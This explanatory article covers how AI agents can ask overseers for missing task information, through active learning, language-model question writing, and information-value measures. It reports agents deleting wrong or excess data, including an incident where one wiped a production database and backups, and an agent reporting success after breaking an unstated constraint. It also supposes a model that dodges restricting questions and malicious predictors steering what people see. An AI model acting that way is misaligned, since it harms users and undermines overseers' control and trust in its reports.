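# How AI models can ask their overseers for the information a task requires

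## What it means for a model to query its overseer

An AI model that lacks a fact about its task can sometimes get it by asking the person who set the task. Suppose a manager at an online shop tells an AI agent (a language model with tools for running commands and changing files) to "remove inactive customers from the database". "Inactive" could mean that a customer has bought nothing for 12 months, or that the customer has closed their account. A customer who last ordered 14 months ago and still has an open account would be removed under the first definition but not the second. The agent can't tell from the database which definition the manager had in mind.

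The agent can guess, choosing the reading that the surrounding files make more likely, and start deleting. It can rely on its training, which may have given it a habit of reading such words one way. Or it can ask the manager, "By inactive, do you mean customers with no purchase in 12 months, or customers who have closed their accounts?" Guessing and relying on training overlap, because a model's training shapes which reading looks likely to it. Asking differs from both because it gives the agent a fact it did not have.

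Coding agents often guess when instructions are vague. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 69 kinds of routine software and server maintenance, each worded in 32 ways from fully explicit to vague, and let them act without confirmation. Across five pairings of model and agent software, the agent changed the wrong object or changed more than the job needed in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted. The description of the target mattered most. When the instruction named one unique object, agents did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted, compared with 8.6% when the wording was vaguest and fitted several objects. "Inactive customers" is ambiguous in this way. The models tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-v4, are well behind the best of late 2026, and many products keep the confirmation step that the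 experiment removed, so the results apply to unsupervised agents, not typical use.

Ji and colleagues also describe a real incident from 2026, in which an agent was reportedly working in the staging environment of a company called PocketOS, a test copy of its system. The instruction did not restrict the agent to that copy. The agent deleted the production database and the backups, and car-rental businesses that relied on the system lost service.

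### Overseers, queries and missing information

The overseer is whoever has both the authority and the knowledge to say what the model should do. During training, the overseer is a trainer; for standing rules, it is the developer who deploys the model; for a particular job, it is usually the user. In the shop, it is the manager. A warehouse clerk may know what the company means by "inactive" but is not the overseer, because the clerk has no say over the customer database. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines a user as whoever issues the initial request, whether a person or an AI. If a chatbot consults a specialist medical agent, the chatbot is the user, and it keeps that role and its authority when the medical agent asks it a question.

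A query is a question that the model itself composes and sends to its overseer. In experiments, it can be sent through a simple tool that takes a line of text and returns one, like the "ask_human" function in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026). A label request looks similar to the overseer, but an algorithm picks a case and a person judges it: "Customer 4812: inactive, yes or no?" After enough answers, the system may infer the rule. Research on choosing such cases well is called active learning. A label request also fixes the form of the reply in advance, so a manager who uses "inactive" to mean expired trial accounts can only answer yes or no for each customer and hope the system infers that definition. In reply to a query, the manager can state the definition directly.

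A model queries its overseer to get task-specific information, meaning facts about what the task requires that the model cannot work out or look up and that the overseer can supply. For example, the name of the column that stores the last purchase date does not qualify if the model can read the database's structure. Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) make this measurable in *AppWorld-UL*. They took well-defined errands in a set of simulated apps, removed or changed particular facts, and gave the missing ones to a simulated user as a list of questions and answers. If the agent asked about anything else, the user told it to decide for itself. An agent built on GPT-5.5 completed 12.8% of the tasks when the user refused to tell it anything, and 78.1% when its instructions included the missing facts from the start. So the agent could rarely work out the missing facts by exploring the apps, as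 the definition requires.

A task is underspecified when its instructions fit several outcomes and the overseer would not accept all of them. If the manager would be happy with either reading of "inactive", the model has nothing to ask. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, sort the gaps by what the missing information concerns (the goal, the context or the constraints) and by whether the instruction is ambiguous about it or omits it. The shop's request could have gaps of every kind. "Remove" may mean erase or move to an archive, which is a gap in the goal. The company may keep two customer databases, which is a gap in the context. The manager may not have mentioned that records with unpaid invoices must stay, which is a missing constraint.

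These gaps cause different failures. In tests of 20 pairings of model and agent software, Huang and colleagues found that unclear goals cut the rate of finished tasks by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints cut that rate by only 2.1 points, but they cut the rate at which agents kept to the constraints by 73.0 points. An agent that does not know about the unpaid invoices meets no obstacle, so it deletes them and reports success.

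### What training gives the model to go on

A language model is a neural network that learns to continue text. In its initial training, called pretraining, it is trained on a very large body of writing and adjusts its internal numbers to better predict each next fragment of a word. It learns grammar, a great deal of general knowledge and a sense of what people usually mean by a word like "inactive". Developers then train it further on examples of instructions with good responses, so that it answers requests instead of merely continuing them.

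Next usually comes reinforcement learning from human feedback. Reinforcement learning is training by reward: the model tries things, and the training procedure makes whatever scored well more likely. Having people score every attempt would cost far too much, so developers train a second model to stand in for them. This is the reward model, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, gives its purpose as keeping human preferences in the reward while reducing how often anyone has to supply them. People see a prompt with two responses and pick the better one. The reward model learns to give each response a number such that the preferred one tends to score higher. In the usual formulation, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the probability that a person prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ for prompt $x$ is

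$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score. Equal scores mean even odds. A lead of one point means about 73%. The language model then practises against these scores, typically with a penalty that stops it from drifting too far from where it started, as the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes.

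The formula also makes clear what this kind of training cannot provide. Imagine that 100 people compare two plans for the manager's request, and that 70 prefer the plan that deletes customers with no purchase in 12 months. The reward model fits these votes best by scoring that plan higher by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. Reinforcement learning then pushes the agent toward the purchase rule whenever someone makes such a request, and that includes the people who meant closed accounts. Another thousand votes would make the 70% more precise. They would say nothing about which group this manager belongs to. (Developers can also let people rate a response that asks, and so train the model to ask, but the fact itself still has to come from the manager.)

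### Messages that resemble a query

An agent that asks "May I delete these 4,210 records?" is requesting permission. It has already interpreted the task, and a yes authorises the deletion without confirming that interpretation. Feng and colleagues similarly distinguish a user who acts as a consultant from one who acts as an approver. An agent writing a report might ask a consultant what the report should look like, but it would choose a format itself and ask an approver only to confirm it. Deployed products also separate the two. Anthropic's coding agent needs permission to run commands or edit files, and separately asks for clarification as needed, according to AI Agent Index's *Claude Code*. Approving permission prompts can become a reflex, and Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that users approve 93% of them. Most of those actions may well have been fine, but a manager who approves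 the deletion without checking how the agent selected the records has also accepted its guess about which ones to delete.

Requests for information and requests for permission can overlap, because what the overseer will allow can be task-specific information. "Should records with unpaid invoices stay?" is a query about a constraint, even though the answer also gives or withholds permission. Huang and colleagues count both kinds of request as clarification, but not an agent's checks on its own work, so their clarification rates are not rates of querying in the narrow sense of requesting information.

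Sometimes the agent knows exactly what the manager wants and is stuck anyway. "The database refuses my password, can you send a new one?" asks for technical help. Such requests make up a good share of the occasions on which a working agent turns to a person. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company had its model Claude sort the reasons why Claude Code stopped, in a sample of 500,000 completed turns:

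| Reason for stopping | Share | Nearest type of message |
|---|---|---|
| Offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Often a query |
| Gather diagnostics or test results | 21% | Technical help |
| Clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Query |
| Request credentials or access | 12% | Technical help |
| Get approval before acting | 11% | Permission |

The right-hand column is an interpretation, and its top row is doubtful. Whether to delete or archive something depends on what the manager wants, but choosing between two ways of indexing a table is probably an engineering matter that the agent could settle alone. Between an eighth and a half of these stops are therefore queries in the narrow sense.

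An agent may also write, "I am about 60% sure that inactive means no purchase in 12 months." This report of uncertainty may be honest and useful, but it requests nothing, and the agent can send it and carry on deleting. The software around a model can affect whether it asks a question or only reports its uncertainty. Ji and colleagues ran Codex-5.1-mini in two such programs. It asked a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex and 10.5% in OpenCode. In another 25.7% of the OpenCode runs, it stopped with an analysis, a plan or a dry run and left the user to notice what was missing. They suspect that the Codex program makes asking an obvious option, but they did not test that.

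Finally, a question can be a test. Suppose the agent has found a company handbook that defines inactive customers as those with closed accounts, and it asks the manager for the handbook's definition to see whether the manager knows it. The agent already has the answer, so it learns only about the manager from the reply. A genuine query could use exactly the same words. The two differ in what the agent knew when it sent the message, which a transcript of the conversation may not show.

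### Why the idea matters for alignment

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what the people responsible for them intend. Paul Christiano's *Efficient feedback*, an undated essay on the website Arbital, explains why getting enough human judgment is a problem for that effort. For a task like image classification, people can label a set of pictures once, and many models can learn from it. Feedback on a model's own behaviour is harder to reuse for other models. Christiano's example is a system that answers questions. If it were trained to copy human answers, a good answer that differed from the human one would get no credit. The system also would not learn to admit when it does not know a common-sense fact, because the people it copies know such facts. Scoring the system's own answers avoids both problems, but the scores are specific to that system. Another system would answer differently,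 and so will this one once it has learned a little, so people have to keep scoring.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same expense. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes large, high-quality sets of human preferences as costly and slow to collect, and distinguishes training on a fixed set from training that collects new comparisons along the way. With the second approach, developers can refresh the reward model with judgments of the updated model's responses, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* explains, but each refresh takes more human time.

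Christiano thinks the interaction is worth paying for where developers can afford it, because more of it tends to be better for keeping AI under human control. Several approaches that interest him also need a lot of it. He asserts this preference more than he argues for it, but the shop example supports it, since an answer before the agent erases any customers is worth much more than a correction after it has erased the wrong ones. But if human judgment stays expensive, developers have a reason to choose methods that use less of it.

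His remedies aim to get more use out of each human judgment. One is to train the system with a reward model, which learns to predict people's ratings and takes their place. Another is active learning, which directs human attention to the most informative cases. A third is semi-supervised learning, which combines a small amount of labelled data with a large amount of unlabelled data. Researchers usually take the kind of feedback as given, but he also suggests experimenting with different kinds to find the most efficient.

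That suggestion leaves the most room for a model to ask its own questions. One answer about what "inactive" means lets the model classify every customer in the table, whereas a yes-or-no label classifies one customer and gives only a hint about the rest. The answer may be useful for less time, since it applies to this manager and this job, while labels can keep shaping the model afterwards. The model also has to notice that the word is ambiguous before it can ask, which labelling doesn't require. *Efficient feedback* does not itself describe a model that asks questions, but Christiano's essay on semi-supervised reinforcement learning, a setting in which the agent sees its reward on only some of its attempts, does.

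## Selecting examples and writing questions

Suppose an AI model pays a company's invoices, and the finance manager wants to approve the large ones personally but has not told the model what counts as large. The limit could be any multiple of €10 from €10 to €10,240, which gives 1,024 possibilities. The model could ask the manager for the limit. With active learning, the manager would instead mark a series of invoices as needing approval or not, and the model would infer the limit.

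### How an algorithm chooses what to label

*Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) describes pool-based active learning, a common form in which the system has a few labelled examples and a large pool of unlabelled ones. The system estimates how uncertain the label of each example in the pool is and sends the most uncertain example to a person to label. It then adds the label to its training data, updates the model and repeats the cycle.

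For the invoices, the algorithm can keep a list of the limits that are still possible. An invoice for €5,125 splits the list in half, because it needs approval only if the limit is €5,120 or less, which is true of 512 of the 1,024 possible limits. If the manager's limit is €6,000, the answer is no, and only the limits from €5,130 to €10,240 remain. The algorithm next picks an invoice for €7,685, which splits those 512 in half. This time the answer is yes, which leaves 256. Because 1,024 is $2^{10}$, ten answers leave one limit.

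Random selection would need far more requests. Suppose the pool contains 1,023 invoices, one for each gap between neighbouring limits. To be sure of the limit, the system needs labels for the invoices just below and just above it, and random picking takes about 680 requests on average to reach both. The difference grows with the number of possible limits. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* gives the example of a threshold that takes a million random labels to learn, or about 20 well-chosen ones.

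Most of this saving comes from skipping questions whose answers the system can already infer. Once the manager has said that €5,125 needs no approval, the system doesn't need to ask about €900. If it draws invoices at random but skips any for which all the remaining possible limits give the same answer, it needs about 13 requests on average, compared with ten if it picks the best invoice every time. Dasgupta calls such learners "mellow" and shows that they can make similar savings in a wide range of problems.

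Practical problems rarely come with a complete list of possible rules, so algorithms choose examples in other ways. Uncertainty sampling picks the example whose probability under the current model is closest to 50%. Query by committee trains several models on the same labels and picks the example on which they disagree most. Settles reports that a committee of two or three models can work well.

The savings are usually smaller than with the invoices. Settles describes a test in which a classifier learned to tell baseball messages from hockey messages. After 30 labels, it was right 81% of the time with uncertainty sampling and 73% of the time with random selection. In some experiments active learning did worse than random selection, and Settles warns that publication bias may make its overall record look better than it is. The chosen examples also suit the model that helped choose them, so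 they may be less useful for training its successor. Inconsistent labels reduce the savings too. If even the best rule disagrees with 10% of the labels, Dasgupta's analysis implies that active learning needs roughly a tenth as many labels as random selection to learn that rule very precisely, instead of exponentially fewer.

Asking "What is the limit?" avoids all this and settles the matter in one exchange if the manager knows the answer. The manager can also reply, "€6,000, but I want to see anything from a new supplier." The halving procedure cannot reveal that second rule, because every possibility on its list is a limit on the amount. Asking directly can also fail to reveal it, if the manager just answers "€6,000".

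### Examples that people cannot label

An algorithm can construct an example whose label would be especially informative, instead of choosing one from a pool. In 1992, Baum and Lang tried this with people labelling images of handwritten characters for a neural network. According to Settles, many of the constructed images were unrecognisable hybrids of several characters. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) describes a typical image as a blur midway between a 5 and a 7. The attempt failed because people labelled such images very inconsistently.

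Better image generation would not entirely solve this problem. Borderline examples are informative because the possible rules classify them differently, but people are also least consistent about these examples. Angluin and colleagues suggest letting the person answer "I don't know" and then accepting either classification. This is reasonable when a person can't tell whether a blur is a 5 or a 7, because they have no grounds for objecting to either. It is less reasonable for a borderline customer record that the system might delete.

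### What different questions return

Labels are only one of the things that a question can return. For the invoices, the main possibilities are:

| The question returns | Example | What the answer settles |
|---|---|---|
| A label | "Does this €5,125 invoice need your approval?" | One invoice, with a hint about others |
| A comparison | "Which of these two would you rather check yourself?" | Which matters more, but not where the limit is |
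| A demonstration | "Can you show me how you would handle this one?" | One case, including the steps |
| Whether a feature matters | "Does the supplier matter, or only the amount?" | Which facts the rule depends on |
| A rule | "What is the limit?" | Every invoice that the rule covers |
| An open answer | "How do you decide which invoices to check?" | Whatever the manager thinks to mention |

Rothe, Lake and Gureckis, in *Asking useful questions*, hypothesised that people often prefer richer questions to requests for labels. Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, found that people strongly preferred richer questions. They showed 12 people two videos of each of four simple tasks, such as stacking coloured circles to represent a sandwich. The participants could ask as many questions as they liked before doing the task themselves.

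People asked an average of about 41 questions each. Of these, 82% were about a feature of the task ("Can I use other colors?"), 14% asked whether an action was correct, and 4% asked for a demonstration. Most questions were narrow, with people guessing at a rule and checking the guess. Yes-or-no questions made up 81% of the total, and only 10% of the feature questions asked what values a feature could take ("What is the limit?").

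In a second experiment, 18 people taught a humanoid robot to pour cereal, add salt to a salad and pour a soft drink, and the robot asked them scripted questions. Thirteen of the 18 thought the feature questions were the smartest. Ten found label requests the easiest to answer, though the differences in ease were not statistically significant. On average, people took 3.3 seconds to answer a label request, 7.2 seconds to answer a feature question and 24.1 seconds to respond to a request for a demonstration. But the robot had to perform a whole movement before asking for a label, which took 14.1 seconds, compared with 9.6 for a feature question. The total time for the question and answer was therefore about the same for labels and features.

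Cakmak and Thomaz paired each kind of question with one skill, and the robot learned nothing from the answers. The experiment therefore shows how people experienced the questions, but not which kind would have taught the robot most. It also shows that questions inviting a one-word answer can miss a qualification. One participant said yes to the robot, then noted on the questionnaire that the method "would only work for a full box of cereal".

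### Letting a language model write the questions

Unlike a robot with scripted questions, a language model can follow up on an answer like that. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes its questions better than the alternatives. They call their approach Generative Active Task Elicitation, or GATE. They gave GPT-4 a topic and its conversation so far with a person, and told it to write the most informative next question. After five minutes, GPT-4 used the conversation to predict what the person would say about new cases.

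Li and colleagues tried three formats. In the first, GPT-4 wrote open questions, such as what hobbies a person enjoys and why. In the second, it wrote yes-or-no questions. In the third, it invented examples for the person to label, such as an article about fusion cuisine. The third format resembles what Baum and Lang tried, but a language model can write a plausible headline that people can judge. In early trials, Li and colleagues also let people chat freely with the model, but it repeated itself or lost track of the task, so they kept to fixed formats.

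The 388 participants each worked on one topic with one method. The topics were which online articles a person would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like. On every topic, some participants wrote a description of their preferences instead of answering questions. For the articles, others labelled real examples that the system picked from a collection of 160,000, either at random or by active learning.

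The score was the probability that GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer. If GPT-4 predicted an 80% chance that someone would want to read an article, it scored 0.8 if they did and 0.2 if they didn't. Li and colleagues measured, minute by minute, how far this score rose above GPT-4's score with no information about the person, and took the area under the resulting curve. This meant a method did better if it raised the score sooner. They registered their experiments and analyses in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering measure afterwards.

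| Topic | New cases per person | Open questions compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 16 | Written descriptions, random examples, selected examples | Significantly better than all three |
| Stealing bread | 28 | Written descriptions | No significant difference |
| Email addresses | 54 | Written descriptions | Significantly better |

Li and colleagues show the sizes of these gains only in charts. An earlier version of the paper, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), gives a rough count, with GATE methods beating written descriptions in 7 of 10 settings on the measure that rewards speed and in 6 of 10 on the score after five minutes. In the 2025 version, many of the advantages were not statistically significant on the final score alone. So asking questions often got useful information from people sooner, but it is less clear that it got more in the end.

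People's answers differed enough that there was something to find out. The variation averaged 0.77 bits per case, where 0 means that everyone agrees and 1 is an even split. A question that divides people 77 to 23 has about this much variation. People also overestimated how well they had described themselves. Those who described their taste in articles rated their coverage 5.3 out of 7 before they saw the new cases and 3.9 afterwards. For the bread scenarios, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. Participants generally found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing a description, and often less so.

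The email result is weaker than it looks because written descriptions, which were the basis for comparison, made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than no information at all. One participant, for example, wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". Only the invented examples were significantly better than no information on this topic. When Li and colleagues had the newer GPT-4o make predictions from the same conversations, open questions still clearly worked best for articles but did less well for email addresses. GPT-4o took some answers too literally. One person answered no when asked whether an address should contain a full stop after the @ sign, so GPT-4o predicted that they would reject "user@domain.edu", but they accepted it. Li and colleagues treat the answer as noise, but the person may have meant that the full stop was optional.

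A model can also ask poor questions. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with Mixtral, an open model, Mixtral performed comparably overall but tended to keep asking about one subject. One participant who mentioned post-apocalyptic fiction got repeated questions about it. When the participant asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked whether they had read about running as preparation for a disaster.

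The advantage over algorithmic selection was measured on one topic, with about 30 people per method, and against a simple algorithm that sorted articles into 15 groups and took one from each group in turn. In trials with simulated people, this algorithm performed about as well as two other ways of selecting articles, but a stronger algorithm might have come closer to GPT-4. On the other hand, GPT-4 is far behind the models of late 2026, and Li and colleagues did not train it to ask good questions.

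### Aiming comparisons at what the teaching missed

GATE relies on the language model to identify what information is missing. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) instead calculate what is missing, and use words to help the person answer. Their robot arm learns how to carry an object, such as a mug of coffee, from a person's demonstrations. The person may carefully keep the mug away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to people. If the robot treats both habits as equally deliberate, it infers that the person does not mind hot coffee being close to people.

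The robot describes each path by its features, such as the distance to the laptop, and gives each feature a weight that reflects how much it matters. It sorts the features into three groups. An earlier method from the same researchers separates features the person taught well from those they neglected, based on how features vary across the demonstrations, and a language model picks out irrelevant ones, such as the distance to an apple. The robot then keeps what it learned about the weights of the well-taught features, discards what it learned about those of the neglected ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero.

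Next, the robot shows the person two paths and asks which is better. It chooses the pair for which the person's answer should most reduce its uncertainty. Since nearly all of its remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, the two paths tend to differ in those. Before the person answers, the robot explains what it is unsure about and asks them to concentrate on it. The method is in this respect active learning with an added explanation, because the algorithm still chooses what the person judges.

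The explanation changes how the robot interprets the answer. Merker and colleagues use the same formula for preferences as reward models do, but split the score into features:

$$P(\text{person prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_l \beta_l w_l (\phi_l(A) - \phi_l(B))}}$$

Here $\phi_l(A)$ is the value of feature $l$ for path $A$, $w_l$ is its weight, and $\beta_l$ is how much the person attends to it. Suppose that path $A$ stays one unit further from people than path $B$, and that the person attends only to this, with $\beta_l = 1$. The person will choose $A$ about 88% of the time if the weight is 2 and half the time if it is 0, so choosing $A$ is evidence for the larger weight. The robot sets $\beta_l$ to 0 for every feature that the explanation leaves out, so it learns nothing about those features from the answer.

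In simulations of two kitchen and desk scenes, Merker and colleagues compared the adjusted beliefs with standard active learning from the same demonstrations. They scored each method by how well its top-ranked paths satisfied the simulated person's true preferences. Across 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the adjusted beliefs scored an average of 13.0% higher after five comparisons and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four comparisons in one combination. But when the robot wrongly classed a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded good information and started at a disadvantage.

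Explanations did not help the simulated person much. With one neglected feature, they helped at first, but performance declined as the comparisons continued. For example, the robot kept learning about the distance to people but learned nothing about how to balance it against the distance to the laptop.

The study with real people gave a different result. Twelve participants answered ten comparisons for each of two tasks in each of four conditions, with or without adjusted beliefs and with or without explanations. Adjusted beliefs and explanations each significantly improved what the robot learned (both $p < 0.001$), and combining them improved it more than the two separate gains would predict ($p = 0.002$). The most likely reason for the difference is that the simulated person considers every feature equally when no explanation is given, so an explanation can only narrow their attention.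 Real people overlook things, and an explanation can correct that.

Explanations also made the comparisons easier to answer and their purpose easier to understand, and they reduced the perceived workload. They did not significantly increase people's sense that they could express what the robot needed to learn, and participants did not rank the conditions with explanations significantly higher. Some participants liked having a feature to concentrate on, while others wanted to balance the features themselves. The study was small, and Merker and colleagues gave the robot the list of neglected features, so the study did not test how a wrong diagnosis by the robot affects real people's results.

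### Mistakes that a model does not ask about

If the model that pays the invoices is sure that only the amount matters, it may ask for the limit and never ask about new suppliers. An untrustworthy model could notice the gap and still avoid a question whose answer would restrict it. An algorithm outside the model does not depend on the model noticing the gap or cooperating. This is the best reason to keep algorithmic selection even when a model can ask good questions.

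This argument does not support every algorithm, because many rely on the model's own confidence. Dasgupta gives an example of items in four groups along a line. The two groups at the ends contain 90% of the items, so the first random labels are likely to come only from them. The learner then draws a boundary in the middle and keeps requesting labels for items close to it. It never checks a small group further to the left, about which it is confidently wrong. Even with unlimited labels, it settles on a rule that is wrong 5% of the time, although another rule would be wrong half as often.

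A learner that requests a label wherever the surviving rules disagree would check that small group, because the rules disagree about it. But this works only if the correct rule is among those the learner is considering. If every rule it considers is a limit on the amount, they all agree that a €50 invoice from a new supplier needs no approval once the manager has let a larger invoice through without it. The learner would then not ask about the €50 invoice.

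Random checks do not depend on anyone's list. Suppose that 10% of invoices are small ones from new suppliers. If the manager labels 30 randomly chosen invoices, there is a 96% chance that at least one will expose the mistake. If such invoices make up only 0.1% of the total, the chance is 3%. Random checks are therefore likely to catch common mistakes but not rare ones, which can still do serious harm.

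Christiano posed an open problem about finding the rare questions that a system gets wrong. The system answers 100,000 questions a day by predicting what a person would say, and the person has time to answer only one of them. A day is bad if even one prediction is unacceptable. The system must choose the person's question each day to keep the number of bad days as low as possible, even if the errors are in the worst possible places. In Christiano's example, choosing at random leads to about a million bad days. If the system instead kept an explicit list of candidate predictors, of which at least one in a thousand was good enough, asking each day about the question they disagreed on most would limit the bad days to about 1,000.

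A neural network does not come with such a list. It is an opaque predictor, meaning it gives answers without showing which alternatives it considered. One could have the network predict which questions it will answer badly, but it may answer badly because the person's reply is inherently hard to predict, in which case the reply would teach it little. The most useful questions are those on which the network does much worse than a good predictor would, and Christiano saw no clear way to estimate that difference from the network's own outputs.

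*A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* considers a simpler case, in which at least one of several predictors is good and the others may be malicious. Searching for the question on which they disagree most would be dangerous, because a malicious predictor could deliberately disagree about some strange question that does harm when a person reads it. The scheme therefore uses only questions that arise in ordinary work. If the predictors that have done well so far roughly agree, the system gives their shared answer. If they disagree significantly, it asks a person, uses that answer and scores each predictor against it.

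The shared answer is safe as long as the good predictor is among those that agree on it. In the simplest case, predictors give definite answers and the system drops any that is wrong, so every disagreement removes at least one predictor. Ten predictors can then cause at most nine requests. Predictors that give probabilities are harder to rule out, and the scheme still lacked a proof that the system would rarely need to ask. A disagreement may also arise when there is no time to wait for a person. The proposed remedy is to forecast which questions are coming and ask about disputed ones early. The search for disputed questions has to be weak and must not examine the predictors' internals, or a malicious predictor could again influence which question the person sees.

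The requirement that one predictor be good is hard to meet when the predictors are language models trained on much the same text. If all of them have learned to judge invoices only by amount, they will make the same predictions about invoices from the new suppliers, and the system will pay those invoices without asking the manager.

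## How much a question is worth

Researchers measure the worth of a question in two ways. Expected information gain measures how much the answer is expected to reduce the model's uncertainty about what the overseer wants. Value of information measures how much the answer is expected to improve the model's decision. The two measures can differ, because an answer may greatly reduce the model's uncertainty without changing what it does.

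The shop manager's request to "remove inactive customers" illustrates both. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.7 to "inactive" meaning "no purchase in 12 months" and 0.3 to it meaning "closed accounts".

### Expected information gain

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits. It is zero when the agent is sure, and one bit when two readings are equally likely. For probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$ the formula is $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, so the agent's uncertainty about the manager's meaning is 0.88 bits. The expected information gain of a question $q$ is the entropy before asking minus the average entropy after the answer:

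$$\text{EIG}(q) = H(\theta) - \sum_y P(y \mid q)\, H(\theta \mid y, q)$$

Here $\theta$ is what the overseer wants, $y$ is a possible answer, $P(y \mid q)$ is how likely that answer is, and $H(\theta \mid y, q)$ is the uncertainty that would remain after hearing it. If the manager always answers correctly, no uncertainty remains, so asking which reading is right gains the full 0.88 bits. In the invoice example, each well-chosen invoice gained one bit, while asking "What is the limit?" gains all ten.

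The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed the measure in 1956 for choosing scientific experiments, as *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) notes. When a model asks an overseer a question, the question corresponds to the experiment and the answer to its result.

The same quantity can be calculated from the answers:

$$\text{EIG}(q) = H(y \mid q) - \sum_\theta P(\theta)\, H(y \mid \theta, q)$$

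The information a model gains from a question is the uncertainty about the answer, minus the uncertainty that would remain even if the model knew what the overseer wanted. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game of guessing a famous person. "Is this person European?" gains 0.80 bits, because the answer is uncertain (0.97 bits) but would be nearly certain if one knew who the person was (0.17 bits). Whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal is almost as uncertain (0.89 bits), but asking gains only 0.01 bits, because knowing who the person is would hardly help to predict the answer (0.88 bits).

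### Value of information

Ronald Howard's 1966 paper *Information Value Theory* is the usual reference for the second measure, though Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer had published related work in 1961. The value of information is the most a decision-maker should pay to learn something before deciding. It depends on the consequences of the decision as well as the probabilities.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language models. Let $b(\theta)$ be the probability that the agent gives to each thing the overseer might want, and let $U(\theta, a)$ be how good action $a$ is if the overseer wants $\theta$. Acting at once is worth

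$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, U(\theta, a)$$

which is the expected result of the best available action. The value of a question is

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q, b)\, V(b_y) - V(b)$$

where $b_y$ is what the agent would believe after answer $y$. So for each possible answer, the agent works out what it would do next and how well that should turn out. It averages these results and subtracts what it could expect without asking.

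Suppose that removing the right customers is worth 10 and removing the wrong ones costs 20. If the agent acts on the likelier reading, the expected result is $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 20 = 1$. This is slightly better than doing nothing, which is worth 0. With a correct answer the agent always gets 10, so the question is worth 9. Changing the circumstances changes the value:

| Circumstances | Expected result without asking | Expected result after asking | Value of the question | Information gained |
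|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong removal costs 20 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 0.88 bits |
| The agent can undo a wrong removal, at a cost of 1 | 6.7 | 10 | 3.3 | 0.88 bits |
| A wrong removal costs 20, and the manager answers correctly 90% of the time | 1 | 7 | 6 | 0.46 bits |
| Both readings select the same customers | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.88 bits |

In the last row, the customers without a recent purchase are exactly the ones who have closed their accounts. The agent would learn just as much about what "inactive" means from the manager's answer, but it would delete the same records either way.

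An unreliable answer can also be informative but worthless. Suppose the agent can undo a wrong removal with a loss of 1, and the manager is right only 70% of the time. The answer carries 0.10 bits, but after hearing "closed accounts", the agent would consider the two readings equally likely. Deleting by either rule would then be worth 4.5, so the agent would have no reason to change its plan. If a wrong removal meant a loss of 20, the same answer would be worth 2.1, because hearing "closed accounts" would lead the agent to leave the data alone.

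The most informative question is therefore not always the most useful one. Suppose the agent also has to send the manager a list of the deleted customers, sorted by name or by date. It thinks the manager is equally likely to prefer either order, so asking would gain one bit. But the wrong order would be a loss of only 0.5, so the question is worth 0.25. The agent also thinks there is a 5% chance that the manager wants to keep records with unpaid invoices. Deleting those by mistake would be a loss of 100, and keeping them unnecessarily would be a loss of 10. Without an answer, deleting them has the lower expected loss, 5. Asking about the invoices gains only 0.29 bits but is worth 5, which is 20 times as much as the sorting question.

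Dong and colleagues' agent decides whether to ask by subtracting a cost $c$ from the value of each question. It asks the question with the highest net value if that value is above zero, and otherwise acts.

### One question at a time or a planned sequence

That rule considers only the next question, so it can go wrong when questions are useful together. Suppose the company has two customer databases, the agent does not know which one the manager means, and it now considers both readings of "inactive" equally likely. The agent succeeds only if it chooses both the right reading and the right database. Success is again worth 10, and any mistake is worth −20.

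With no answers, the agent has a one in four chance of success, so it does better to leave the data alone. If it learns only which database to use, it still has an even chance of deleting the wrong customers. Deleting would have an expected result of −5, so the agent would do nothing. Learning only the definition leaves it in the same position. Each question is worth nothing by itself, but the two together are worth 10. If asking each one subtracts 1 from the result, an agent that looks one question ahead asks neither, while an agent that plans both gains 8.

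Information gain avoids this problem here because each answer removes one bit of uncertainty, whether or not the agent can act on it yet. This is one reason to use it even though it ignores the stakes. *BALAR* (Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox, 2026) also shows that choosing the most informative question each time gains at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the information from the best fixed set of the same number of questions, provided the answers depend on each other only through what the overseer wants. This guarantee does not extend to the value of the decision, as the two databases show.

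The standard mathematical model for planning ahead is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of:

- states, which here are the combinations of what the manager wants and what the databases contain;
- actions, which are the questions the agent could ask and the deletions it could make;
- a rule for how each action changes the state;
- observations, such as the manager's replies, with their probabilities in each state;
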